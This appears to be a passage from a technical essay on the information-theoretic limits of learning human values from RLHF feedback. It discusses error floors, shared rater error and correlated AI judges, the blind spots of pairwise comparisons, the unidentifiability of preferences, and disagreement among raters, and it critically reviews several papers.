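The floor can also be very low when mistakes are small. For rankings, Cao measures loss as the share of pairs in the wrong order, and the smallest mistake reverses one pair. The earlier rater's eleven considerations form 55 pairs, and their ranking has 25.3 bits of uncertainty. After one answer of 2.5 bits, the floor is (1/55)(1 − 3.5/25.3), or 1.6% of pairs. Candidate rankings that differed more from one another would give a higher floor, but a learner that almost never finds the exact ranking may still order nearly all the pairs correctly.

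Cao pairs the floor with a loose upper bound on the error. With a capacity of 2.5 bits, this upper bound can't guarantee a loss below 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many labels there are.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies a fixed target. In its model, each comparison gives the true difference in reward between two outputs plus a random error. The paper proves that as comparisons accumulate, the reward model's estimates of these differences converge on the true ones, and the language model's behaviour converges on that of an ideal person who embodies collective human preferences.

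Convergence may be slow. In one case, the guaranteed uncertainty is inversely proportional to a power of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that power is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million only halves the uncertainty. The proof assumes that raters' judgments centre on the true difference, so it rules out a ceiling from noise alone, but not one from bias.

### A theorem that assumes the gap

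Rodriguez Dominguez argues that a learner that gets all its information about the target from human supervision can't reach the best achievable error, even with unlimited data. According to the main theorem, the learner's error will always exceed the best achievable error by at least some positive amount γ.

In the proof, a learner with enough data finds a rule that fits the human answers as well as possible. The theorem's third assumption is that every such rule is worse than the best rule by at least some γ > 0, so the conclusion restates the assumption. The theorem is true, but it gives no reason to believe that real raters leave such a gap, or any idea of its size.

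Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the gap to noise, distorted preferences and the detail that people lose when they put judgments into words. Noise shouldn't be on this list. In the paper's own illustration, the human signal is the truth plus a bias, a loss of detail and a random error that averages zero. A learner that minimises squared error learns the average signal for each input, and the random error doesn't affect that average. With unlimited data, only the bias and the lost detail contribute to the gap.

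Another theorem in the paper, about RLHF, is false as stated. According to the theorem, training must settle on a suboptimal behaviour if raters' bias differs between behaviours. But if raters only exaggerate how good the best behaviour is, their bias differs between behaviours and training still picks the best one.

The paper also reports experiments in which a model had to pick the better of two outputs using a human signal, an outside signal or a mixture of the two. The human signal came from a reward model.

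| Task | Human signal only | Mixture | Outside signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real human preferences between chat answers | 40–44% | 44–47% | Not given |
| Artificial task with a known target | 49% | 50–51% | 51% |
| School mathematics | 70% | 87–100% | 100% |
| Programming | 48% | 48% | 100% |

Every model did worse on real preferences than the 50% expected from guessing. The lowest accuracy was 34.9%, after training on 2,000 pairs, and reversing that model's answers would have made it right 65.1% of the time. Lost information should push accuracy toward 50%, not below it, so these results suggest a mistake in the setup, such as reversed labels or scores. Accuracy with the human signal also rose to between 43.7% and 45.7% with 16,000 pairs, so these experiments aren't evidence of a floor.

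The 100% scores don't show much either, because the outside signal was whether an answer matched the answer key in mathematics and whether the code passed its tests in programming. The human signal in programming came from a model of style, and there was little reason to expect it to detect working code. The mixture did not improve on that signal, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to the way the scores were rescaled.

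The argument about outside signals is sound without the experiments. If V is the target, Y the human answers and A an outside signal, then

I(V; Y, A) = I(V; Y) + I(V; A | Y).

The last term is the information A adds about V beyond the human answers. If it is positive, the learner has more information, and if A supplies everything that was missing, the floor disappears. A rater may overlook a bug that a test run exposes, or a false claim that a search would correct. Such signals are mostly about facts, though. A test can show that a program works, but not whether anyone should want it. The information about people's values that a model gained in pretraining also comes from outside the raters' answers.

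### Errors that raters share

Bias becomes a ceiling when raters have it in common. Suppose n raters each score an output, and let s be the variance of the outputs' true values. Each rater makes an individual error with variance u, and all of them make the same shared error with variance c, perhaps because they all trust a confident tone. If everything is Gaussian, the average score carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + s/(c + u/n)) bits.

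Adding raters shrinks the individual errors but leaves c untouched. The table uses s = 1 and u = 1.

| Number of raters | Bits with a shared error of 0.25 | Bits with no shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | 1.16 | No limit |

Ten raters give almost as much information as a hundred. If the developer halved the shared error, for instance by giving raters a way to check claims, ten raters would provide 1.22 bits, more than any number of raters could provide without that change.

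Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for information sources in general. They found that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. In the table's example, ρ is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so ten raters are worth 3.6 and no number is worth more than 5.

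Recent measurements mostly concern AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they agreed.

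Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten AI judges comparing pairs of answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Better models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

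Kohli gives effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges, so people's errors seem to overlap less. But Kohli took the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make would count as the right answer, and the comparison can't detect the kind of shared human error that matters most here.

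A judge whose errors differ from everyone else's can be worth adding even if it is less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies alone reached 93.3%, so independence can't always make up for lower accuracy. By the same reasoning, an AI judge could add information to human ratings if it makes different mistakes from the human raters.

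*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the average error on each question from the error that remains in each rough numerical estimate. Within a team, the remaining errors were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, so averaging could cancel them. Pooling 8 to 15 different models reduced the average errors by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.65, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of 2.8 to 3.9.

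The formula limits what people can reveal about one output. A developer can learn more by asking about other outputs, but any habit the raters share will affect those answers too. If all raters favour longer answers, a hundred thousand of their choices will train the reward model to favour length with great confidence. Agreement between raters won't expose such errors, so developers need other evidence to find them, such as test results or a slower review by people who know what to look for.

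### What perfect rankings leave out

Comparisons can also omit something that matters even when raters make no mistakes and agree about everything. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example of a language model that has three strategies for answering, A, B and C, but can't tell three kinds of request apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The table adds numbers to this example, with two possible sets of values for strategy C.

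| Request | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C, first case | Value of C, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Raters rank C second for every request in both cases, so they give the same answers to every possible comparison. But C is the best strategy in the first case and the worst in the second. Standard RLHF in effect counts how many other strategies each one beats, so it picks A both times.

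Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pretrained model and any training method that relies on comparisons alone, there is some set of values for which the trained model falls far short of the best one available. The ratio of the best model's performance to the trained model's grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the developer can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that people's actual values produce such a gap.

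The problem affects strategies that are rarely the favourite but nearly always good. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's habit of going back to check its reasoning is one of them. It prevents mistakes on hard problems but looks like wasted effort when the first attempt was right. They took 50 questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. A language model acting as judge preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. The test doesn't establish that people would do the same.

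Noise in raters' choices can help a learner estimate how far apart two values are. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, they will choose A over C only slightly more than half the time when the values are 1 and 0.9, and more often when they are 1 and 0.1. Perfectly consistent raters would choose A every time in both cases, so the learner couldn't tell the gaps apart. But to estimate a gap from noisy choices, the learner has to know how the noise depends on the gap. Zhao and colleagues prove that their limit remains under another plausible rule, in which the odds of choosing an output are proportional to its value. Xing's result that choice frequencies alone can't separate value from attention is another reason to be cautious about inferring values from them.

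A few ratings largely solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that always gets within a constant factor of the best result if raters also answer a small number of questions about how good something is. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In the table's example, a single rating of C would show whether it was worth 0.9 or 0.1. The limit therefore comes from the format of the question, and people can supply the missing information if asked.

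### Choices need an assumption about the chooser

A choice reveals a preference only if we assume something about how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

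A rater who always picks the more accurate answer may value accuracy and choose well. They may also value inaccuracy and always choose the worse option by their own standards, or have no preferences and pick accurate answers out of habit. All three explanations predict every choice perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any set of values.

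An AI system that is wrong about a person's reward function could lose a lot of value. Regret is the value lost by not acting in the best possible way. Whatever the system does, at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so an explanation in which the person wants the opposite and chooses the worst option is about as simple as the sensible one. An explanation in which the person wants nothing can be even simpler, because it leaves out the complicated ways real people fall short of their goals. The argument about simplicity is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

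Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that it can't get from observation. RLHF already makes one, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the output they value more at least half the time, which rules out a perverse rater. Few people would object to this assumption, and one sentence is enough to state it, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't limit how many bits about values a learner can receive once it has the assumption.

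If raters consistently favour longer answers, they may value detail or they may mistake length for quality, and more choices of the same kind won't show which. A developer could point out the padding and ask the raters to choose again. If they change their minds, that is evidence of a mistake only if people's considered judgments are assumed to reflect their values better than their quick ones. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share many such assumptions. A language model could learn these assumptions from text, but a developer would still have to decide to rely on them.

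### When raters want different things

The formula for shared error treats every other difference between raters as noise, but some of those differences reflect their values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research showing that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, different interpretations or differences in what people care about. One dataset it discusses, PRISM, contains the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries.

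Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice, and everyone chooses without error. If a learner starts with no information about which style is more popular, one person's choice provides only 0.03 bits about that. Pooling the answers treats the other 0.97 bits as noise. But once the majority preference is known, a person's choice provides 0.97 bits about which kind of advice that person wants. The developer loses this information by not recording who gave which answer.

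With more labels, a developer can measure the 60% more precisely, but if the model has to treat all users alike, at least 40% of them will still get advice in a style they like less. This limit comes from using one policy for everyone, and would remain even if the developer knew each person's values perfectly. The labels also can't determine whose preferences should prevail.

A model that adapts to each user avoids that compromise but needs information about each one. Cao's theorem does apply here, because every new user is a new target and may give only one or two answers. With a million equally likely value functions and one answer of 2.5 bits, the floor is again 0.825. Learning from other people can reduce the number of possibilities, and therefore the number of answers the model needs from each new user.

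Personalising only makes sense if a person's answers reflect stable preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues show that they sometimes don't. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They classified the cases largely by whether the content seemed like something a person could have a preference about, so the exact split depends on their judgment.

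In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Less consistent people tended to rate the prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), which fits the earlier finding that removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted the averages. Part of this correlation may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

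Asking a rater the same question twice can reveal answers with no stable preference behind them, but not differences in how raters understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, but their scores will look like a conflict of values even if they would want the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria and revising the question before treating the disagreement as a difference in what people want.
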